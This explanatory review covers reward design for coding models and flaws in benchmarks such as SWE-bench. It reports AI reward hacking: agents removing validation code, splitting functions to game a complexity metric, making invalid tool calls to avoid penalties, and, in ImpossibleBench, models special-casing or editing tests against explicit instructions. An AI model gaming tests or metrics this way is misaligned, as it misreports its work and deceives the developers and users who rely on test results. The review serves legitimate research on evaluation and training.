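| All-or-nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| CodeLift without credit for work in progress | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Full CodeLift | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The model could learn from about 75% of the groups under CodeLift, compared with 48% under the all-or-nothing reward. The gain on Verified is too large to come from the choice of issues, but Xu and colleagues trained this model only once with each reward, so some of the gain could be luck. On Pro, a rival weighting scheme adapted from programming contests came within 0.7 points of CodeLift. With a stronger starting model and different training tasks, CodeLift's lead over the all-or-nothing reward on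 Pro was only 1 to 1.7 points.

CodeLift is a better way to learn correctness from tests, and it can discourage patches that break old features. But it doesn't reward tidy code, because two patches that pass every test get the same final score no matter how much duplicated code either contains.

### Whether training on tests causes sloppiness

Since clean and sloppy passes get the same advantage, training on tests might seem neutral about style, leaving a model about as sloppy as it was before. But a style that passes more often gains ground even if no reward mentions it. Take the earlier group of eight attempts, and suppose that four of them rewrite a whole function while four change a single line. If two of the rewrites pass and only one of the small edits does, the advantages add up as follows:

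```text
four rewrites    = 2 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77 = +1.0
four small edits = 1 × 1.29 − 3 × 0.77 = −1.0
```

Training would then favour rewriting, even though the reward doesn't specifically favour it. The same applies to anything else that raises the pass rate, including cheating. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised an agent's success rate to 65% because the agent had learned to remove validation code.

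The best evidence that such a drift happens comes from Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, who compared the same models before and after GRPO training with a reward for correct repairs alone. The models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had to fix bugs in short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Ke and colleagues counted how many repairs passed the tests, and how many both passed and changed no more of the program than the reference fix did:

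| Model and language | Correct: before | Correct: after | Correct and minimal: before | Correct and minimal: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 47.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% | 68.4% | 36.7% | 8.5% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% | 80.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% | 47.9% | 34.1% | 18.6% |

After training, every model fixed more bugs, but a smaller share of its correct repairs were minimal. For the larger model in Verilog, that share fell from 64% to 12%. It fell from 63% to 43% even for the 3B model in Python, which made about as many minimal repairs as before. The training data and the number of steps don't explain the change, because Ke and colleagues trained a 7B model on the same data for the same number of steps but included edit size in the reward, and 81.6% of its Python repairs were both correct and minimal.

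The oversized repairs that other models produce suggest that large edits don't usually leave code cleaner, though they can. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) classified 530 such repairs from five leading models. All passed their tests but changed far more than they needed to. Of these, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching the existing code, and 35% changed the program's outputs or side effects. These habits resemble the ones that make the long version of `total` sloppy, but the classification doesn't show how the models acquired them.

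So training on tests alone can make at least one kind of sloppiness worse, but it's unclear how far this extends. Ke and colleagues used small, older models and short programs, and they measured the size of edits, not duplication or complexity. No one appears to have published measures of duplication or complexity, or maintainers' verdicts, for the same large coding agent before and after training on tests alone. Differences between finished models, such as those on SlopCodeBench, don't isolate the effect of this training, because a new release changes much more than the reward.

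Some experiments come close to answering this question. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained one copy of a model with a quality score in its reward and another without it. The copy trained without the score wrote code that scored lower. They don't report the model's score before training, so that copy's code could have become worse during training, stayed the same or even improved a little.

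Test-based training can't be the only cause either. Before any of Ke's training, about 30% of the 7B model's correct Python repairs were larger than necessary. Kadam mentions that wordiness may also come from the earlier training stage in which models learn from human preferences. Research on that stage found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses, though it didn't look at code quality.

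Rewarding a model for passing tests can improve qualities that tests measure, such as speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that adding tests designed to measure speed made a model's programs faster under an ordinary test-based reward. Qualities that tests can't detect may get better or worse, depending on which habits help the model pass.

Training on correctness alone can also make a sloppy coding habit harder to remove. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) reports that this training often concentrates a model's attempts on repeated versions of the same implementation. If that implementation is sloppy, later training has few clean alternatives to reinforce.

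### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO has a known flaw that looks like a simple explanation for bloated code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the algorithm favours length in some responses, because it divides each response's effect on the weights by the number of tokens in it. With the advantages from the earlier example, the push on each token would be:

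| Response | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passes (+1.29) | +0.0129 | +0.0032 |
| Fails (−0.77) | −0.0077 | −0.0019 |

Among responses that fail, longer ones get a weaker penalty per token, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Among responses that pass, the bias favours shorter ones, so it doesn't explain why models write long code that passes its tests.

It could still contribute indirectly, if a model that fails often becomes wordy in general and carries the habit over to its correct answers. Little evidence supports this so far. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on mathematics, where removing the division made wrong answers substantially shorter. They measured the length of the whole response, including the model's reasoning, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026)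 describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO and more pronounced in a related algorithm called GSPO.

Some developers have removed the division anyway. The code editor company Cursor did so for its own coding model, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, a step that greatly exaggerates small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

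Even so, that model developed sloppy habits during training. It began leaving long chains of reasoning in its code comments, and Cursor says it adds further rewards when it notices such behaviour. The model's reward already covered more than tests, including coding style and the length of the agent's work, so test results alone can't explain the habits.

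## Adding code quality to the reward

A training program that rewards tidy code needs a quality score for every attempt. Maintainers can't review every patch, so developers have tried basing the score on static analyzers, the size of the patch, rubrics applied by a second language model, and records of what users do with the code. They also have to combine the score with the test results, and doing this badly can teach the model to submit an empty file.

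### Static analyzers

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a system built around two kinds of analyzer. The first is MyPy, an existing tool that checks whether a Python program uses types (kinds of value, such as numbers and text) consistently. In one example, a function for converting temperatures declares its input as text and then does arithmetic with it. MyPy reports that error, and also that the function doesn't declare what type it returns. The second analyzer, which the researchers wrote, looks for security flaws by tracing whether a user's input can reach a sensitive place, such as a database query, without any safeguard.

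REAL adds the analyzer's verdict to the test results:

```text
quality = 1 if the analyzer finds nothing, otherwise 0
tests   = share of unit tests passed
reward  = α × quality + (1 − α) × tests
```

The weight α sets the balance between the two. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

For maintainability, Yao and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,038 programming puzzles and tested them on 519 others. They also trained copies with only one half of the reward:

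| Model and reward | Passes tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B, both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B, both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

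Adding the quality term to the reward did not make the larger model's code less correct. When the small model was trained on MyPy alone, its code almost always passed MyPy but solved almost none of the tasks. In early experiments on another set of tasks, a model trained only on quality learned to submit empty code or comments, which contain nothing for an analyzer to report. Prompting helped much less than training. When the untrained 7B model was prompted to write maintainable code, 16.0% of its solutions passed both checks.

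These gains are large but narrow. The same MyPy check was used to compute the reward and to measure quality, and a model can pass it without improving a program's structure. Both versions of the shop's `total` function would fail the check because they declare no types. Changing the first line of each to `def total(prices: list[int]) -> int:` would make both pass, but the long version would still have its duplicated lines and its wrong comparison.

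Training on tests alone can badly damage a quality that the tests don't check. One set of tasks required database queries that resist SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into an input field. Before training, 88% of the 7B model's programs passed the security check. After training on tests alone, only 6% did, and the two smaller models also fell below 10%. After training with both halves of the reward, all of the 7B model's programs passed. In contrast, training on tests alone hardly changed how often a model of the same size passed MyPy.

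Yao and colleagues also replaced the security analyzer with hand-written security tests. The 7B model then wrote database programs that were both correct and secure 76.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% when it trained with the analyzer. But the analyzer also scored the results, which gave the model trained with it an advantage.

Robeyns and Aitchison, whose comparison of models trained with and without a quality score came up earlier, used a much broader set of checks. Their library combines existing analyzers with new ones and looks for complex functions, unused code, poor names, missing documentation, security flaws, slow operations and careless error handling. Each finding has a weight according to its severity, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical flaw:

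```text
quality = 1 / (1 + sum of the findings' weights)
reward  = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality
```

A program with no findings scores 1. One low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score, and one critical finding reduces it to 0.09. The format term rewards the model for putting its answer in a single well-formed block of code.

Robeyns and Aitchison found that the puzzles in standard benchmarks were too simple to show differences in quality, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 200 new problems. They trained three small models with and without the quality term and tested them on held-out problems:

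| Model | Quality: without | Quality: with | Tests passed: without | Tests passed: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The same library supplied both these quality scores and the reward, so human raters checked the Qwen result. They saw pairs of unlabeled solutions in random order, one from each copy of the model, and chose the one they thought was higher quality. They preferred the quality-trained copy's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that training improved something people value, at least in short programs by one small model.

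One published pair shows what the raters may have been responding to. The version without quality training imports a module it never uses and adds up numbers in a loop. The version with quality training declares its types and uses `sum`, but it also starts by checking for an empty list, which the rest of the function would have handled anyway. SlopCodeBench treats such redundant checks as sloppy, so two reasonable quality scores can disagree about the same line.

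### Penalties on patch size

A training program can measure the size of a patch without any analyzer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, used size when training a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs. They scored sample patches like this:

```text
score        = credit for a patch that applies + credit for tests passed − size penalty
size penalty = the smaller of (rate × size of the edit) and a fixed cap
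```

The cap keeps a fix that needs many lines from losing too much. A second model learned to predict these scores from the patches alone, and its predictions served as the main reward. The model trained with this reward resolved 40.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 17.8%. The results cover only how many issues were fixed, so they don't show whether the penalty made patches smaller.

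Ke and colleagues' experiment on short programs provides better evidence. In it, adding edit size to the reward greatly increased the share of repairs that were both correct and minimal. The measure was again closely related to the reward, but maintainers at least care directly about edit size.

A size penalty suits bug fixes better than other work. For the shop's delivery bug, it favours changing `>` to `>=` over adding a special case for orders of exactly 50. If deleted lines count as changes, it also favours keeping the long version of `total` over cutting it to three lines. A model trained this way could learn to avoid the tidying that keeps a growing program manageable.

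### Rubrics graded by a model

A language model with a rubric can judge things that analyzers can't, such as whether a patch fixes the cause of a bug or only the symptom. In *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, a model grades each attempt on seven criteria. One of them, with 15% of the total weight, is whether the patch is minimal, fixes the root cause and stays within files that the agent actually read. The other six concern how well the agent tested its own work. Scores on the criteria rose during training, but the agent was trained on those same scores, so the rise shows only that it got better at satisfying this grader.

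Rubrics can also grade how an agent worked. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that an agent on a long task has many chances to work inefficiently without changing the final test result. It proposes a reward model that uses rubrics to provide the feedback that the test result doesn't. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that rubrics flagged unnecessary edits and unhandled edge cases in patches that passed their tests. A reward based on such a rubric could give different scores to attempts that a test-based reward scores the same.

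Cosine, a company that trains coding agents, describes a similar process for its own models. It verifies that an edit is correct, then grades its quality, and combines the two in the reward. Cosine grades the edit in a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase, so the grade can reflect whether the edit reuses existing code instead of duplicating it. This should help most with duplicated code that an analyzer might miss because it is written differently from the original.

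The grader is the weak point. Kadam cites a study in which a language model's scores for the readability of Python code had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02, where 1 would be perfect correlation). Kadam's own grader, designed not to favour code for its length, had a correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's own ratings. Without this precaution, a grader may score longer answers higher, and training would then reward bloat. Kadam found no study of code that controls for length bias in a training reward.

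### Users' behaviour

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs its test suites to check for regressions, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

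Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

When an edit stays in the codebase, a user has accepted it for a real project, but users can keep sloppy code because it works or because they never read it. Jackson and colleagues mention that most feedback arrives within an hour of the edit, whereas bad structure causes trouble when someone has to change the code weeks or months later. The figures show that users were somewhat more satisfied, but they don't separate cleaner code from code that is simply more correct, so they are useful but indirect evidence about sloppiness.

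### Style rewards and hints

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reward for Composer 2, a later version, covered correctness, succinctness and adherence to software engineering principles. Cursor added separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for careless use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The habits Cursor noticed during training included writing the long comments described earlier and ignoring every tool except the command line.

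Another penalty limited the agent's effort:

```text
penalty = ((1 + k × effort)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))
```

Effort is a weighted total of the text the model produces and reads, its tool calls and its turns, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising effort from 0 to 3 increases the penalty by 2 points, but raising it from 15 to 18 increases it by only 0.7. This strongly encourages the model to be quick on easy tasks and gives it more freedom on hard ones. Because an agent writes code through tool calls, a longer patch also raises the penalty slightly, but the penalty doesn't distinguish bloated code from long reasoning.

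Cursor evaluates code quality internally with a rubric that covers both code and comments. The published results for Composer 2 cover only accuracy, tokens and cost, so they don't show how much cleaner the style rewards made the model's code.

A single reward is a poor way to correct one bad line in a long attempt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method. The training program picks a message in which the model could have done better and inserts a short hint just before it. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. Training then adjusts the weights, for that message only, so that the model's probabilities without the hint move towards those with it.

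Suppose a model is about to add up a list of prices with a loop. Without a hint, it might choose `sum` with a probability of 0.3. With the hint "Python has a built-in function for adding up a list", the probability might rise to 0.9. Training would push the unhinted probability from 0.3 towards 0.9, even though the loop passed every test and was a tiny part of the attempt.

In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and a hint reminding it of the available tools corrects the mistake. Cursor says it also used the method for coding style, but gives no separate results for that. The method has an advantage over a style score because it gives the model no extra number to inflate. However, it depends on good hints, since a bad hint would teach a bad habit just as directly.

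### Adding the score or gating it

Suppose that a developer gives quality a weight of 0.8 and tests a weight of 0.2. One option is to add the two scores. Another is to use a gate, which sets the reward to 0 unless all the tests pass:

| Attempt | Tests | Quality | Added reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Works but messy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Works and clean | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

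With the added reward, the empty file scores higher than the messy solution. The gate keeps a model that rarely writes clean, working code from learning to submit empty files.

A smaller weight on quality also helps. An empty file earns the full quality weight, while a working program earns at least the test weight, so every working program scores higher than the empty file if the quality weight is below 0.5. Robeyns and Aitchison's formula lacks this protection. A well-formatted file with no findings and no working code would get 0.70, while a program that passed every test but had one medium-severity finding would get 0.64. Their Qwen and Llama models still passed slightly or considerably more tests with the quality term. OLMo, the weakest of the three, passed fewer. Quality may have been an easier source of reward for it than correctness, though they didn't test this explanation.

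REAL also adds its scores, and its models didn't collapse either. So adding the scores can work, but whether it is safe depends on the weights and on how often the model can solve the tasks. Masud and colleagues advise using preference rewards only for secondary goals and making them conditional on correct execution where possible. Kadam found that every reinforcement learning method that avoided degenerate code combined quality with some measure of correctness.

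A strict gate has a cost early in training, when the model often learns nothing from a task because every attempt fails. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, deal with this by giving failed programs small rewards for getting further. Their goal was fast code, but the same structure could be used for tidiness:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 |
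| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct | at least 0.15, more if fast |

No failed program can earn more than a correct one. A correct program's reward depends mainly on how much it closes the runtime gap between a slow baseline and an expert's version. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's version takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the model's program closes 6 seconds of the 8-second gap and earns 0.75. It gets another 0.16 for beating the baseline, and would get 0.10 more if it matched the expert.

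Jing and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward and two simpler ones, then tested it on 306 new tasks:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| Staged reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |

With the staged reward, 85% of correct programs beat the baseline, compared with 63% when the reward covered only correctness. Running time was both the reward and the final measure, but that is less of a problem here because users value speed in itself. The gain was smaller on a different benchmark, where programs ran 3.9% faster on average on problems that the model solved both before and after training. Jing and colleagues don't establish that this was more than chance.

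A gated quality score also lets the model learn from tasks on which all eight attempts pass, which test-based training wastes. If four of the attempts have a quality of 0.9 and four have 0.3, a reward equal to quality gives the clean attempts an advantage of +1 and the messy ones −1. However, GRPO would give the same advantages if the qualities were 0.91 and 0.90, because it divides by the standard deviation. Cursor stopped doing this because it exaggerates small differences, and here it would give a grader's random errors as much weight as real differences in quality.

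### Gaming the quality score

A gate stops a model from earning a reward for empty code, but it doesn't stop a working program from earning a high score by a trick. The shop's `checkout` function had a complexity of 12, which gave the program an erosion of 0.79. Suppose the reward for a program that passes its tests is 1 minus its erosion, or 0.21 in this case. The model could cut the function in two at an arbitrary point:

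```python
def checkout(order):
    state = checkout_part_1(order)
    return checkout_part_2(order, state)
```

If the parts have complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to 0 and the reward rises to 1. The program behaves as before, so it still passes every test, as the gate requires. But a programmer who wants to understand the checkout now has to read three functions instead of one and work out what `state` contains. Jackson and colleagues give splitting code into artificially small functions as an example of how models learn to game a complexity metric.

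Other scores have similar weaknesses. A model could satisfy many of MyPy's checks by declaring values as `Any`, a type that accepts everything. CORE is a tool that revises code until the analyzer CodeQL accepts it. Kadam cites a user study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions CodeQL had accepted. CORE doesn't train a model, but a training reward based on CodeQL would favor the same unsatisfactory changes.

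Composer found ways to exploit the reward from users as well. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. In a less obvious case, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

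Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the reward, because users object when a model doesn't do the work. The argument is convincing for tricks that annoy users immediately, such as asking endless questions, but less so for a pointless split deep in a file that nobody opens.

Cursor's main defence is to monitor training and fix the reward each time the model finds a way to game it, which works only when somebody notices the gaming. According to Kadam, stronger studies give credit for quality only when the code passes tests, and then evaluate the model with a different measure from the one used in the reward, but few studies do both. Using a different measure for evaluation can reveal gaming, though it doesn't prevent it.

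### Whether the gains hold on other measures

Kadam's review covers 124 studies that trained models for some aspect of code quality. Most targeted speed or security, and a minority targeted readability and maintainability. While 114 measured correctness, only 15 measured any other quality besides the one they were trying to improve. About a fifth used human evaluation. Some filtered their training data for quality and then measured only whether the resulting model's code worked.

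To get comparable figures, Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 26 billion parameters, in three ways. The first was fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate solutions that pass their tests and have no analyzer findings. The second used pairs of passing solutions and taught the model to prefer the one with fewer findings. The third was GRPO with a reward for passing the tests with no findings. In every case, including the untrained models, the program drew four solutions to each task and kept the one that an analyzer-based ranking put first:

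| Training | Analyzer issues per 1,000 lines (31B / 26B) | Complexity (31B / 26B) | Model's grade, 1 to 5 (31B / 26B) | Human rating compared with no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 / 20.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 | 4.48 / 4.27 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 9.6 | 4.54 / 4.37 | +0.05 |
| Preference pairs | 15.1 / 16.7 | 8.7 / 9.7 | 4.51 / 4.19 | +0.02 |
| GRPO | 12.9 / 14.0 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 4.51 / 4.44 | +0.07 |

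GRPO reduced the analyzer's count by about a third, but that count isn't an independent measure because it includes reports from the analyzers used for the training signal. The differences in complexity were within the margin of error, and the grade from a separate language model improved clearly for only one of the two Gemma models. The human ratings, also on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed, with a margin of error of 0.26 points. GRPO had no detectable effect on correctness in programming contests held after the models' training data ended.

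This seems to conflict with the finding that raters preferred the quality-trained Qwen model in nearly four out of five comparisons. Several differences between the experiments could explain it. People notice small differences more easily when they compare two programs side by side than when they rate each one separately. The Qwen model was also much smaller than the Gemma models, so it may have had more obvious faults to correct. And for Kadam's untrained models, the cleanest of four solutions was already being selected, which may have provided much of the improvement that training would otherwise bring.

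Both experiments measured the quality of the trained models' code only on short, separate tasks. Kadam also ran the trained models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks in whole codebases, but reports only whether that code worked. Neither experiment had maintainers judge whether they would accept the trained model's patches, or had anyone build on its code later.

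## When passing the tests misleads

Test results determine how models rank on a benchmark and which attempts training reinforces, so wrong results distort both. The tests may be faulty and give a genuine attempt the wrong grade, or the model may find a way to pass without doing the task. Developers need to repair faulty tests and, to reduce cheating, limit what a model can see and change.

### False passes and false fails

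A false pass is a wrong solution that the tests accept. One SWE-bench task concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites, which has to hand a password to a database program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # human fix, simplified
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # no conversion
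```

The version without the conversion crashes if someone has entered the password as a number. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, because the test tries only the password `'secret'`.

A false fail is a correct solution that fails the tests. One example is a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden tests import the function by it. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests check its behavior. In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having experts review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and filter out those with overly specific tests, but this task remained in the set.

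The pylint example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which also describes a task from the mathematics library SymPy. There, a programmer had fixed three problems in one function with a single pull request. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests check all three, so a patch that fixes only the described problem will fail.

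A test can also have the wrong expected answer. In a project called flipt, the operator "is not one of" originally behaved like "is one of", and the project's tests recorded the faulty behaviour. The benchmark SWE-bench Pro copied those tests, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One of them checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The test expects `false`, so it rejects correct code and accepts code with the bug.

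### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI audited the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 and checked for behaviour missing from the task description in 18.8%. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

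Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, that the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and left 362 tasks unchecked. It was also unlikely to find many false passes, since tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and so were less likely to be picked.

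OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An unfair test therefore favours a model that has memorised the human fix over one that only understands the issue.

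OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this process classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 as broken (34.1%). The flaws were of four kinds:

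- tests that demand implementation details the description doesn't give
- descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce
- tests that accept incomplete fixes
- descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

By then, the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. The engineers considered only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this, but they were the flaw the engineers named most often on only 9.4% of the tasks, which is less than the 14.4-point difference. The models may have passed the other broken tasks through lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

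Independent checks also found many faults, with more emphasis on weak tests. The LessWrong post, which relied on Claude for its analysis, covers 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks and reports that many tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task requires letting people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. A commenter who had checked the whole benchmark judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

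The company Datacurve measured how often tests misjudge a patch in SWE-bench Pro and in its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, collected three attempts at each from ten model configurations, and had a language model judge whether each patch worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and the judging model can make mistakes, but the SWE-bench Pro figures are at least consistent with what OpenAI's engineers found.

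### Repairing the tests

The most direct way to reduce false passes is to add tests. Yu and colleagues built a system, SWE-ABS, that does this in three steps:

1. A language model writes extra tests from the issue and the human fix. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds the lines of code that the fix affects, and the model writes tests for those that no test has run yet.
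3. The model creates mutants, which are copies of the human fix with a subtle mistake that the original tests miss. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each mutant is really wrong. If a wrong mutant still passes, the model writes a test to catch it.

In the shop example, a mutant of the short `total` function might use `>` instead of `>=`. It would pass the three original tests, so the system would need to add a test with an order of exactly 50 to catch it.

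Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The tests from the first step caught at least one bad patch on 190 tasks. The second step, which ran more lines of code, raised that to only 198, and the step that used mutants raised it to 251.

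Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

New tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Both figures assume that the remaining new tests are fair, which is hard to establish.

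Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with PatchDiff, a system that runs a model's patch and the human fix on the same inputs and looks for different results. It found suspicious differences in 260 of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. A patch that differs from the human fix isn't necessarily wrong, because many unusual inputs, like the shop's empty basket, have no agreed answer.

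Sometimes the error is in the program that reads the test results. When another team fixed the program that extracts results from SWE-bench's logs, the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified changed, even though the tests stayed the same.

Adding tests can't reduce false fails, because a patch that fails the old tests also fails the larger suite. One option is to put more detail in the task description. SWE-bench Pro does this with a list of requirements for each task, but OpenAI still found many tests that were too strict. According to the LessWrong post, the lists also often include details that no test checks.

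Another option is to make the tests more flexible. On FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of mergeable code, a language model can adapt the tests to a patch's function names or error messages before the grading program runs them. The maintainers who write the tasks also test their grading by submitting a deliberately wrong solution, which should fail, and a valid but unusual one, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, though elsewhere in the same announcement they apply that figure only to false passes. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE uses hand-written graders that check a program's behavior, not its implementation.

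These methods look promising, but the evidence for both benchmarks comes from the companies that built them. They also need a lot of expert time. SWE-ABS costs about $5 for each task whose tests it improves, but it needs a human-written fix to start from.

### Passing without doing the task

Good tests don't help if a model can get around them. Suppose an agent has to fix the shop's delivery bug and can see the test `total([50]) == 50`. It could add two lines at the start of the function:

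```python
if prices == [50]:
    return 50
```

The test now passes, but a customer who buys two items at 25 each still pays 55. Writing code that checks for the test's input is called special-casing. An agent that can edit the tests could also change the expected answer to 55 or delete the test. Special-casing and tampering with tests are both forms of reward hacking, like the tricks that raise a quality score without improving the code.

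You can't tell such a pass from a genuine one by looking at an ordinary benchmark score. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by making genuine passes impossible. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles, and had a language model make two altered versions of each task's tests. In one version, a single expected answer was wrong. In the other, a new test contradicted an existing one, as if the shop's tests required `total([20])` to be both 25 and 26.

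The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions. Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on the human fix and on an empty patch, and discarded any test that either one passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 cheated on about half of the contradictory ones, and the average for all eight models was 38%. Cheating was much rarer on the puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of those with one wrong answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

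When a single test requires a wrong answer, an agent might pass it because it took the test as a correction to the description. Contradictory tests rule out this explanation, because no sensible program can satisfy both.

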